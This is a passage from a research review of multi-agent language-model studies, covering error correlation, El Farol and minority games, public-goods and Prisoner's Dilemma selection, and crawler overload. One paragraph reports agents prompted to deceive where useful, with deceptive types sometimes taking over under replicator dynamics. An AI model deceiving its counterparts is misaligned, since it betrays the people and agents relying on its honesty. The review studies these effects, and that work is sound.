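- Spiro's correlations would be well above zero even for independent forecasters, because both forecasts in a pair are compared with the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and each reports 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half of the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. Values of 0.74 to 0.82 are therefore not enough to show that the models have the same blind spots. Spiro cites typical values of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from other research.
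- For copies of one model, difficulty and blind spots are the same thing, so the objection doesn't affect the figure of 0.68 as a description of how copies behave. However, Begin and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on misconceptions may have inflated it.
- Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty as measured by the small models, and the average correlation between frontier models barely changed (0.465 before, 0.467 after). Blind spots that only frontier models have can't disappear in this adjustment. But questions that are hard for small models may not be the ones that are hard for frontier models.

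Wrong reference answers can also inflate the measured correlation between very accurate models' errors. If 4% of the reference answers are wrong and two judges otherwise err independently 4% of the time, their measured errors have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong reference answers made little difference for their ten open-weight judges, but those judges made far more errors of their own, which made the effect smaller. Wrong reference answers may therefore account for part of the correlation of 0.56 between the newest models.

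### Can training make errors less alike?

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity between copies to preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour answers that people or other models preferred. In one family of models, it raised the error correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. When Hossain and colleagues tried a different method of preference optimisation on three small models, the average correlation between judges fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

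These results are compatible because Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model, while most pairs of judges in the second experiment used different models. Preference optimisation could make each model more consistent without making different models more alike. The second experiment also ran for only 100 training steps, and Hossain and colleagues don't generalise from it.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer can use a single dataset to train several accurate predictors that rarely all fail on the same case. The answer depends on the source of the errors.

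Retraining on the same data doesn't help if the data lack the necessary information. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that a predictor can learn about only from examples. A dataset of 1,000 applicants contains nobody from this group with probability $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$, and every predictor trained on it may then reject the group's qualified members. Reducing this probability to 1% takes about 4,600 applicants. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to $\ln(1/\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the acceptable probability that all predictors fail together.

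If errors instead come from random choices during training, retraining with new random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for stable learning methods, which usually make the same prediction from a new dataset if the random choices stay the same. For a given case, let $q < 1/2$ be the probability that a single predictor fails, and $s$ the probability that changing the dataset changes the prediction. Then, with probability at least $1-\sqrt{s}$, the developer gets a dataset for which $k$ predictors all fail with probability at most

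$$\left(2q+\sqrt{s}\right)^k.$$

With $q = 0.1$, $s = 0.0001$ and three predictors, this is 0.9%. Three predictors trained on separate datasets would all fail with probability 0.1%. Such stability requires a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to train each predictor on its own part of the data.

Their theory covers predictors that give yes-or-no answers, and they leave models that share pretrained components to future work. If the same reasoning applies to language models, a higher temperature would reduce only the errors that vary from run to run, and reducing the rest would require different training data.

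### Errors, decisions and payoffs

Correlated errors are harmful in some games and useful in others. Suppose two agents read the same status page, and each misreads it with probability 0.2. An agent picks service A if it reads the page correctly and service B if it misreads it. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, they pick the same service with probability $0.68 + 0.32\rho$.

In a coordination game, two agents each earn 1 if they pick the same service and 0 otherwise. As $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1, each agent's average payoff rises from 0.68 to 1. In a congestion game, where each earns 1 only if they pick different services, the average payoff falls from 0.32 to 0. The agents make the same number of errors in both games, and their payoffs are always equal ($\Gamma = 1$). If one agent wants to match and the other wants to differ ($\Gamma = -1$), correlated errors help the first and hurt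 the second.

Larger populations can be just as sensitive to correlation. If 1,000 agents each choose A with probability 0.6 in the two-service game, the number choosing A has a standard deviation of about 15 when their choices are independent. If their choices had a correlation of 0.40, which Begin and colleagues found for the errors of different models, the standard deviation would be about 310.

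But decisions may be more or less correlated than errors on a test. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured decisions directly. They gave 301 people and 16 language models 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. Some participants could name anything, some were rewarded for giving the same answer as another participant, and some for giving a different one. These are the average rates at which two answers agreed:

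| Task | Two people | Two different models | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name anything | 14% | 37% | 58% |
| Give the same answer | 31% | 53% | 72% |
| Give different answers | 4% | 9% | 27% |

Models matched each other more often than people did in every task, but they also responded to incentives, so similarity measured in one setting may not hold in another. The models also differed widely. When copies of the same model had to give different answers, they still agreed 11% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 93% of the time for Gemma 3 27B.

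Telling a model that it was playing against a copy of itself made little difference on average. Having the model list many valid answers and then choose one at random helped. A higher temperature also helped copies differ, but made it harder for them to match. Ballestero and colleagues collected the answers in November 2025. The models were told about a reward but did not receive one.

### Payoff tables between trained agents

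When trained agents play each other, their payoffs have patterns that random payoff tables lack. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, the 2020 study of nine competitive games, describes strategies by their overall strength and by the cycles among strategies of similar strength. Cycles are common among strategies of medium strength and rarer among the weakest and strongest, so a diagram of the game is widest in the middle, like a spinning top.

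For comparison, suppose 100 agents play each other and a coin toss decides who wins each pairing. Each agent then beats about 50 others, give or take 5, and a quarter of all groups of three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. If the stronger agent always won, the number of wins would range from 0 to 99 and there would be no cycles. With ten agents, the chance that one beats all the others is only 2% if coin tosses decide and 100% if strength does.

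Selection among game-playing agents would therefore probably eliminate the weak ones first, and cycles would matter mainly among agents of similar strength. A model with independent random payoffs would not capture this first stage.

The agreement rates that Ballestero and colleagues report for language models can serve as a payoff table. If the payoff is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, the average payoff equals the agreement rate. If the payoff is instead 1 for different answers and 0 for matching ones, the average is one minus that rate. We can therefore treat the choice of model as a population game among users.

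Suppose users choose between two models with the average rates above. In the matching task, a user earns 0.72 against someone with the same model and 0.53 against someone with the other. Users of the more common model earn more, so everyone ends up using the same model. In the task that rewards different answers, a user earns 0.73 against someone with the same model and 0.91 against someone with the other. Users of the rarer model earn more, so the population settles at an even split.

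The payoffs here depend systematically on whether two users have the same model, which helps in some tasks and hurts in others. In a random table with independent payoffs, a model would on average do equally well against itself and against others. Real users also choose models for their quality and price, which could easily outweigh these payoff differences. Models also differ from the average: copies of the smallest DeepSeek model agreed only 39% of the time in the matching task, so some users might do better by choosing a different model from their partner's.

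### When many copies change at once

Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from changes by a single agent. But when a developer updates a model, many agents may change together.

In the first section's example of two communication standards, the first standard pays $x$ and the second pays $2(1-x)$, where $x$ is the share of agents using the first. If all 1,000 agents use the first standard, each earns 1. An agent that switched alone would earn 0.002, so this is an equilibrium. If an update moves 400 agents to the second standard, they earn 0.8, less than before, but the remaining 600 earn only 0.6 and would get about 0.8 by switching. Once they have all switched, everyone earns 2. A developer whose model runs more than a third of the agents can start this process, and one whose model runs more than half can do so without a temporary loss.

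Joint changes achieve less in the two-service game. Suppose the population is at equilibrium and a developer controls 300 of the agents, with 180 on A and 120 on B. Moving 15 of them from A to B reduces the average wait of the 300 from 4 seconds to 3.9925. But A is then faster than B, so 15 of the other agents have a reason to move from B to A, which would restore the old delays. If the developer controlled all 1,000 agents, no others could offset its changes, and it could keep 550 on A, the number that minimizes the average wait.

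In Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium, no group of players can change strategies together in a way that benefits all its members. This is too strict for model updates, because it allows any agents to form a group, including those on rival models. A more suitable test would allow joint changes only by agents that run on the same model.

If two users give the same instructions to a deterministic model, its two copies always act alike and neither can deviate alone, which makes it less clear who the players are. Ballestero and colleagues point out that acting alike guarantees the highest possible payoff when the users need to match and the lowest when they need to differ. The users can still change the outcome by rewriting their instructions, adding randomness or switching models, so it makes more sense to treat the users, rather than the copies, as the players.

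If one company builds a model, runs all its copies and receives their profits, it is natural to treat the company as the player. This treatment is less convincing for a developer that sells access to the public. A buyer and a seller may use the same model to negotiate with each other, so a developer's update that makes the model bargain harder changes both strategies at once. But the developer's payoff comes from selling access and may hardly depend on the price they agree on.

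How similarly agents change their decisions after an update also depends on how much their instructions differ. The studies above compare models at a single point in time, so they do not measure this similarity. A developer could measure it by running the old and new versions on the same sample of users' tasks and checking how often the decisions change in the same direction.

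## What experiments with populations of language-model agents show

Most of the measurements in the last section came from models that answered questions separately. In a population, each agent's choice also changes what the others earn. Researchers have studied language models in this situation mainly by making them compete for a scarce resource or by letting more successful strategies spread.

### The El Farol and minority games

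The economist Brian Arthur introduced the El Farol problem in 1994 and named it after a bar in Santa Fe. Suppose 100 people decide every week whether to visit a bar that is pleasant with up to 60 visitors and unpleasant with more. They can't talk beforehand and know only how many people came in earlier weeks. In *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026), a visitor gains $U$ if the bar is pleasant and loses $C_A$ if it is overcrowded, and anyone who stays home gets 0. Any outcome with exactly 60 visitors is a pure equilibrium, but the game doesn't determine which 60 people go.

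When everyone shares a forecast, acting on it makes it wrong. If 40 people came last week and everyone expects 40 again, all 100 go. The next week everyone expects 100 and nobody goes. Arthur instead gave each agent several forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the opposite of last week", and let it follow whichever had been most accurate recently. Attendance then fluctuates around 60. After a quiet week, some agents' rules predict another quiet week and others don't, so only some agents change their decision.

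Challet and Zhang's minority game is similar but simpler. An odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each agent has a few tables that give a choice for every possible sequence of recent winning sides, and it follows the table that would have done best so far. If all agents had the same tables, they would all choose the same side and lose.

Diverse strategies can balance demand better than random choice. Suppose 40 of 100 agents follow the same rule, another 40 always do the opposite, and 20 toss coins. Exactly 40 of the first 80 go each week, so attendance averages 50 with a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 5 if all 100 tossed coins.

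### How correlated choices spread demand

Suppose $N$ agents each request one unit of a resource with probability $p$. If they choose independently, total demand has variance $Np(1-p)$. A correlation of $\rho$ between any two agents' choices multiplies this variance by $1+(N-1)\rho$, the same factor as in the effective number of agents. For 100 agents with $p = 0.5$, average demand is 50 in both cases, but the standard deviation rises from 5 with independent choices to about 28 at $\rho = 0.3$.

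This correlation arises, for example, if each agent follows a common coin toss with probability 0.55 and otherwise tosses its own coin. Demand is then about 77 requests in half of the rounds and about 23 in the other half. If the resource can handle 60 requests, it is overloaded in 50% of rounds, compared with 2% when agents choose independently.

With capacity for only 40, however, correlation reduces the share of overloaded rounds from 97% to 50% but makes the overloads larger. Correlation therefore makes overload more frequent when capacity exceeds average demand and less frequent otherwise. An experiment that counts only overloaded rounds can miss the harm correlation does by making overloads larger.

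### Commercial models competing for one or two units

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports 43 experiments with groups of three or four agents and a capacity of one or two units. Each experiment lasted 30–100 rounds, and in each round every agent either requested a unit or held back. The agents knew the size of the group, the capacity and the demand in the last 5–10 rounds, but they couldn't communicate. Most had a personality prompt that described them as, for example, cautious, contrarian or optimistic.

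Mori and Johnson's baseline was a group of $N$ agents that each request a unit at random with probability $C/N$, where $C$ is the capacity, so average demand equals capacity. With four agents and two units, these agents overload the system in 31% of rounds. Small models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and large models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%.

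Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make collective failures more likely, but they acknowledge that the runs also differed in their prompts and in how they added randomness to the agents' choices. The 72.5% overload rate also conflicts with the paper's cluster analysis, if both describe the same runs. In a group of four with two units, every overload involves at least three agents, so a 72.5% rate means that the average agent takes part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its large-model runs with four agents into a cluster whose 42 members do so in only 21% of rounds on average.

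The random baseline is also not an equilibrium of the game that the agents played. Their instructions were to maximise their payoff, which was $+1$ for requesting when there was no overload or holding back when there was, and $-1$ otherwise. With four agents and two units, requesting wins if at most one of the other three requests, and holding back wins if all three do. If everyone requests with probability $p$, the two actions are equally good when

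$$(1-p)^2(1+2p) = p^3, \quad\text{or}\quad p \approx 0.65.$$

Overload occurs in 57% of rounds in this equilibrium, so the small models' similar rate of 53.8% is not evidence that they failed to reach it. Mori and Johnson calculate that for three agents and one unit, the probability that produces the most winners causes overload half the time, compared with 26% for their baseline. An operator who wants to prevent overload should therefore change the payoffs, since agents that play this game well will still overload the system.

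Mori and Johnson attribute the failures to similar reasoning, which would make the agents' requests correlated, but their measurements don't support this. When three large-model agents with the same personality prompt competed for one unit, their requests were no more correlated than independent coin tosses. Overload still ranged from 25% of rounds for cautious agents to 89% for optimistic ones, because these agents requested too often. Three independent agents that each request with probability 0.8 would overload the system in 90% of rounds.

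The "tribes" in the paper's abstract are clusters of agents with similar statistics, not groups that the agents formed. The largest cluster contained 48% of all agents, and its members made requests in 85% of rounds on average. The prompts seem to explain much of this pattern, because about three quarters of the agents with an optimistic or trend-following prompt were in this cluster.

The language models in the experiment mostly failed to keep demand near capacity without communicating. The experiment had only three or four agents, so it can't test predictions about large populations, and newer models have since replaced most of those it used.

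Mori and Johnson recommend using a language model to set the probability of requesting and a random number generator to make the individual decisions. This removes the correlation between individual draws but doesn't correct errors in the probability. If 100 copies make the same error on the same data and set the probability to 0.6 instead of 0.5, average demand rises from 50 to 60, even if the draws are independent.

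### When more sophisticated agents do better

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that ran on very small models with 124–410 million parameters. Johnson chose these because a phone or medical device could run them without an internet connection. Each model saw recent demand as a string of digits and predicted the next one. Separate code turned the prediction into $p_{\text{LLM}}$, the probability that demand would stay within capacity. The agent then requested a unit with probability

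$$p\,p_{\text{LLM}} + (1-p)(1-p_{\text{LLM}}),$$

where $p$ is the agent's disposition. An agent with $p = 1$ follows the forecast, and one with $p = 0$ does the opposite.

Johnson compared five kinds of population. In the simplest, each agent requested at random with probability $C/N$. The others added learning, a variety of models or both, and the most sophisticated also let agents form groups with similar dispositions. The three kinds with varied models each played 500 rounds from 20 random starting points at every capacity from one to six.

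When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the coin-tossers caused the least overload. Above this point the result reversed, and populations with varied models and learning had almost no overload. Johnson attributes the reversal to the size of the groups, which typically had three, three and one members. Overload becomes rare once these groups fit within capacity.

There is a simpler explanation. Johnson notes that average demand in the grouping population stayed at about three or four whatever the capacity, whereas the coin-tossers' demand followed capacity by design. We can reproduce the reversal without any language model by comparing seven agents that request with probability $C/7$ with seven that toss fair coins:

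| Capacity | Overload, request probability $C/7$ | Overload, request probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

At a capacity of one, the most sophisticated population overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for fair coins. In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, each agent would request with probability 0.18, and the system would be overloaded in 37% of rounds. The experiment therefore mainly shows the advantage of knowing the capacity. The coin-tossers' request probability reflected the capacity, while the other agents never learned it or the number of competitors.

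An agent that holds back during an overload counts as winning the round. At a capacity of one, overload occurred in 91.5% of rounds, and some agents won in 84% of rounds. Johnson describes this as individuals profiting from collective failure, but most of these wins came from holding back, so the agents didn't get the resource.

The effect of grouping is more relevant to correlation. In a population of 15, letting agents form groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 6 and increased it by 8.9 points at a capacity of 10. Johnson argues that groups limit how many agents act together when capacity is scarce, but leave demand too variable when capacity is plentiful. Grouping may instead have simply spread demand more widely around an average of about 7.5, which would make overload less frequent when capacity is below that average and more frequent when it is above, as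 in the example with 100 agents.

The experiment can't show how language models learn, because the models never changed; separate code adjusted the dispositions and formed the groups. The models are from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, which are several years old. Johnson leaves open whether agents on real devices would form groups on their own.

### Agents that communicate

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), twenty GPT-4o agents moved around a grid with a bar in the middle and could send short messages to others nearby. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside, and only those inside learned whether it was comfortable. The prompt described the situation but did not set a goal or state the threshold.

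In all ten runs, the number of agents in the bar settled slightly above the crowding threshold. Agents inside stayed put in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Agents outside stayed put in 39.0% of steps when the bar was comfortable and 81.2% when it was crowded. They had no direct information about crowding, so they may have learned about it from messages. But the bar was crowded mainly later in the runs, when the agents still outside may have been those least interested in going in.

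This population would have performed terribly by Mori and Johnson's measure, because the bar was overcrowded most of the time once attendance had settled. But it was overcrowded by only a few agents, and attendance did not swing between full and empty. Takata and colleagues compare this behavior to that of people who accept a result that is good enough.

Communication may explain the stability, but so may gradual arrival, since the agents had to walk to the bar. In the two-service game, agents settle when they switch one at a time and overshoot when they all switch at once. The study has no version without messages and no random baseline, so it can't separate these explanations. It shows that agents on the same model, which has since been superseded, can behave differently once they have different memories and positions.

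### Copying successful assistants

The experiments so far kept the same agents throughout. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who could replace their AI assistant with a more successful one. Each user chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either collectively or selfishly. The model wrote a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The programs made all the decisions during play, so simulating hundreds of agents took little compute.

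The users played three games of 20 rounds, in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64:

- In the public goods game, each agent keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone gets two units if at least half of the group contributes. An agent that doesn't contribute gets one unit more than an agent that does.
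- In the common-pool game, agents harvest a resource that regrows, and each can take a normal or a double share. If everyone takes a double share at once, the resource is gone for good.

After four games, each user $i$ compared its payoff $\pi_i$ with that of a random peer $j$ and copied the peer's model and attitude with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_j-\pi_i)}},$$

with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the payoffs are equal, this probability is 50%, and if the peer earned 0.1 more it is 52.5%. Users therefore often copy a less successful peer, but on average the shares move in the direction that the replicator dynamics predict. Occasional random changes kept any option from disappearing permanently.

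After 2,000 generations, the populations looked like this, with welfare on a scale from the lowest possible total payoff (0%) to the highest (100%):

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

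Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some consist entirely of collective users, and these groups do very well. If 40% of users are collective, 2.6% of groups of 4 consist entirely of collective users, but practically no groups of 64 do.

The incentives change with group size too. In the public goods game, an agent that contributes one unit gets back 0.5 units in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so it loses nearly twice as much in the larger group. To separate the two explanations, researchers could raise the multiplier in larger groups to keep the return on a contribution the same.

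Selection also favoured some models over others. In the public goods game, groups using only Gemini's selfish strategies still achieved good welfare, while GPT's selfish strategies produced nearly the worst possible result in large groups. Yet when groups had 64 members, 65% of users ended up with GPT and a selfish instruction, and only 16% with Gemini and the same kind of instruction. The developer of a less exploitative model could therefore lose users to the developer of a model that exploits it, even though everyone ends up worse off.

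For the public goods game, the results in large groups agree with the theory. An agent earns more in any single round by keeping its unit, so payoff-based copying should eliminate contributions. The study provides less evidence about whether populations settle. It reports averages over 100 runs, and the standard errors imply that the share of some options differed by roughly 20 percentage points from run to run. These averages could come from populations that kept changing or from populations that settled in different states.

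The copying rule is also an assumption, since the experiment did not test whether users imitate successful peers in this way. Willis and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to how strongly payoffs influenced copying, although larger groups remained at greater risk of poor outcomes. The models they used were current in early 2026, and at least two of the three developers have since released newer ones.

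### Selection in two-player games

Cooperation often survives when agents meet in pairs. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 1,000 rounds. The four models and three styles of prompt gave twelve sets of strategies. For each set, 12 agents went through a Moran process until only one type remained. In this process, agents with higher payoffs are more likely to produce copies that replace others.

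If payoffs had no effect, each type would take over with a probability equal to its initial share. With four agents of each of the three types, aggressive agents took over in 2–27% of 500 runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, that type took over in 12–65% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

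With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard prompt, aggressive agents earned about 1.2 per round against every type of agent. Cooperative agents also earned 1.2 against aggressive ones, but 3.0 against cooperative or neutral ones. In a population with eight aggressive agents, a cooperative agent therefore earned more on average (about 1.7) than an aggressive one (1.2).

Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that cooperation was the most common outcome for ten of the twelve sets. This result is less informative because cooperative and neutral agents often behaved almost identically. For Claude with the standard prompt, each type took over in 49% of runs, as expected if chance decided between them.

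When each action had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggressive agents did better in all 12 sets. When they started with eight of the 12 places, they now took over in 52–77% of runs. A strategy that cooperates until its opponent defects will sometimes punish an accidental defection, and the opponent may then retaliate.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Willis and colleagues. In a two-agent game, an agent can punish the opponent that defected, whereas agents in the larger games saw only how many others had cooperated. An agent that stops contributing in a group of 64 hurts the other contributors as much as it hurts the defectors.

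Each of Zúñiga Bolívar's populations used strategies from only one model, so the experiment can't show what happens when agents from different developers meet. It also can't show whether the developers' training caused the differences between models, since each model also translated its own strategies into code. Some of the models already have successors.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied agents that could read each other's code. In such games, cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players submit a program that cooperates only with an identical program, each earns 3. A player that switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1.

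In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, the model Kimi-K2 wrote new programs over ten stages, after seeing the opponent's previous program. One type of agent was told simply to maximise its payoff, another to do so without deception, and a third to deceive where useful. They measured the average payoff for each pairing over ten runs and used these averages in the replicator equation.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the non-deceptive or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the initial mix. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every mixed starting point.

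This applies the replicator dynamics to measured payoffs but doesn't test the dynamics, since no population of agents went through the process. The payoffs come from the agents' actual play, so they don't have to be drawn at random. But each pairing was run only ten times, and a small error in one payoff could change which type is stable. Kimi-K2 also now has a successor.

### Do language models adapt as the theory assumes?

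The theory in earlier sections assumes that agents respond to payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in 3,950 games with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability $p$. If every player contributes a fair share of 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 36 units at $p = 0.1$ and 4 at $p = 0.9$. Fair shares are therefore better for the group only if $p$ is above 0.5. It is an equilibrium for everyone to contribute nothing whenever $p$ is below 1, and for everyone to contribute a fair share when $p$ is at least 0.5.

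When all six players used the same model, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. The fifth, Grok, usually contributed over 30. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even at zero risk, when contributions are wasted. Huynh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people responded more to risk. Half of the groups in that experiment met the target when the risk $p$ was 0.9, but none did when it was 0.1.

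A risk-averse player might reasonably contribute a fair share to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything, but risk aversion can't explain contributions at zero risk. The original prompt never stated the player's goal. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, zero-risk contributions fell from 20.9 to 0.3 units for Claude and from 20.0 to 1.4 for Gemini, but Grok still contributed 36.7. Even with this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from low contributions at low risk (7.7 units) to fair shares at high risk (20.1).

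Three of the models could usually identify which of the two strategies had the higher average payoff at a given risk, but they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. A developer who tests an agent by asking it about the game could therefore misjudge how it will play.

The models did respond to other players. Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five programs that followed fixed rules. In the games where these programs contributed a fixed amount, their behaviour explained 69–92% of the variation in the model's contributions for every model except Grok. The level of risk, including its interaction with the type of program, explained at most 5%, whereas risk would have explained half the variation for a player that always chose its best response. The models played optimally in 186 of all 1,000 games with the programs, and in each of those 186 the best response was the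 fair share, which the models tended to contribute anyway.

Best-response dynamics therefore describe these agents poorly. An analyst who predicts how a population will respond to a change in payoffs could be wrong because the agents ignore the change.

The experiment provides less evidence about learning, because each game started afresh and the models had no record of which strategies had worked in earlier games. Mori and Johnson's agents did see their payoffs after every round, but a few responded very little to them. Three agents requested a unit in every round and never got one. A softmax learner would have kept lowering its score for requesting until it tried holding back. These were extreme cases, however, and some prompts told agents to expect the resource to be free.

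The models Huynh and colleagues used are among the newest in these experiments. They are typical of what a company might use to run many agents cheaply, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

### Mixed groups and the size of the population

Huynh and colleagues also combined different models in one group. Qwen usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left groups just short of the target. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached it, but only 11 of 30 groups did when a Qwen agent replaced one of the six. Groups of Claude agents contributed slightly more than necessary and could make up for the shortfall. An agent that always succeeds with copies of itself may therefore fail when one partner is a different model.

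Such behaviour can nevertheless spread. Suppose five agents contribute 20 units each and one contributes 18, so the pool stops at 118. At $p = 0.9$, the five keep an average of 2.0 units each and the sixth keeps 2.2. By holding back 2 units, the sixth agent cuts its own average payoff from 20 to 2.2, but it still does better than everyone else in its group.

If these six agents are the whole population, payoff-based copying favours the sixth agent's strategy. A larger population also includes agents who earned 20 in successful groups. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to calculate the long-run result of copying among all five models. In a population of six, Qwen was the most common model. In a population of 30, Qwen was still the most common at low risk, but Gemini was the most common at moderate and high risk. The switch to Gemini occurred at only seven or eight agents.

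Willis and colleagues found worse outcomes in larger groups, but they varied group size and kept the population at 512, whereas Huynh and colleagues varied the population and kept groups of six. A larger population helps if agents compare themselves with members of other groups, while a larger group reduces each member's influence on the result. An operator who ranks agents only against others on the same task could therefore select the ones that make their teams fail.

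The calculation assumes that new models enter rarely and that agents copy according to payoff, but none of the games tested these assumptions. Huynh and colleagues also report that the most common model could change if payoffs only weakly influenced copying, or if one of the five models was removed.

### Evidence from deployed agents

All the populations in these studies were experimental. Willis and colleagues come closest to deployment when they mention, in their introduction, an incident in which several AI crawlers competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites. The crawlers' combined traffic took some of the sites offline.

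The crawlers clearly overloaded a shared resource, but we can't tell from this case whether they did so because their requests were correlated. Crawlers that choose their times independently will also overload a site if they request too much on average, as the optimistic agents did in Mori and Johnson's experiment. A site operator could distinguish the two causes using logs of when each crawler made its requests. Limiting each crawler's average rate would be enough if the requests were independent, but the operator would also need to spread them out over time if they arrived in common bursts.
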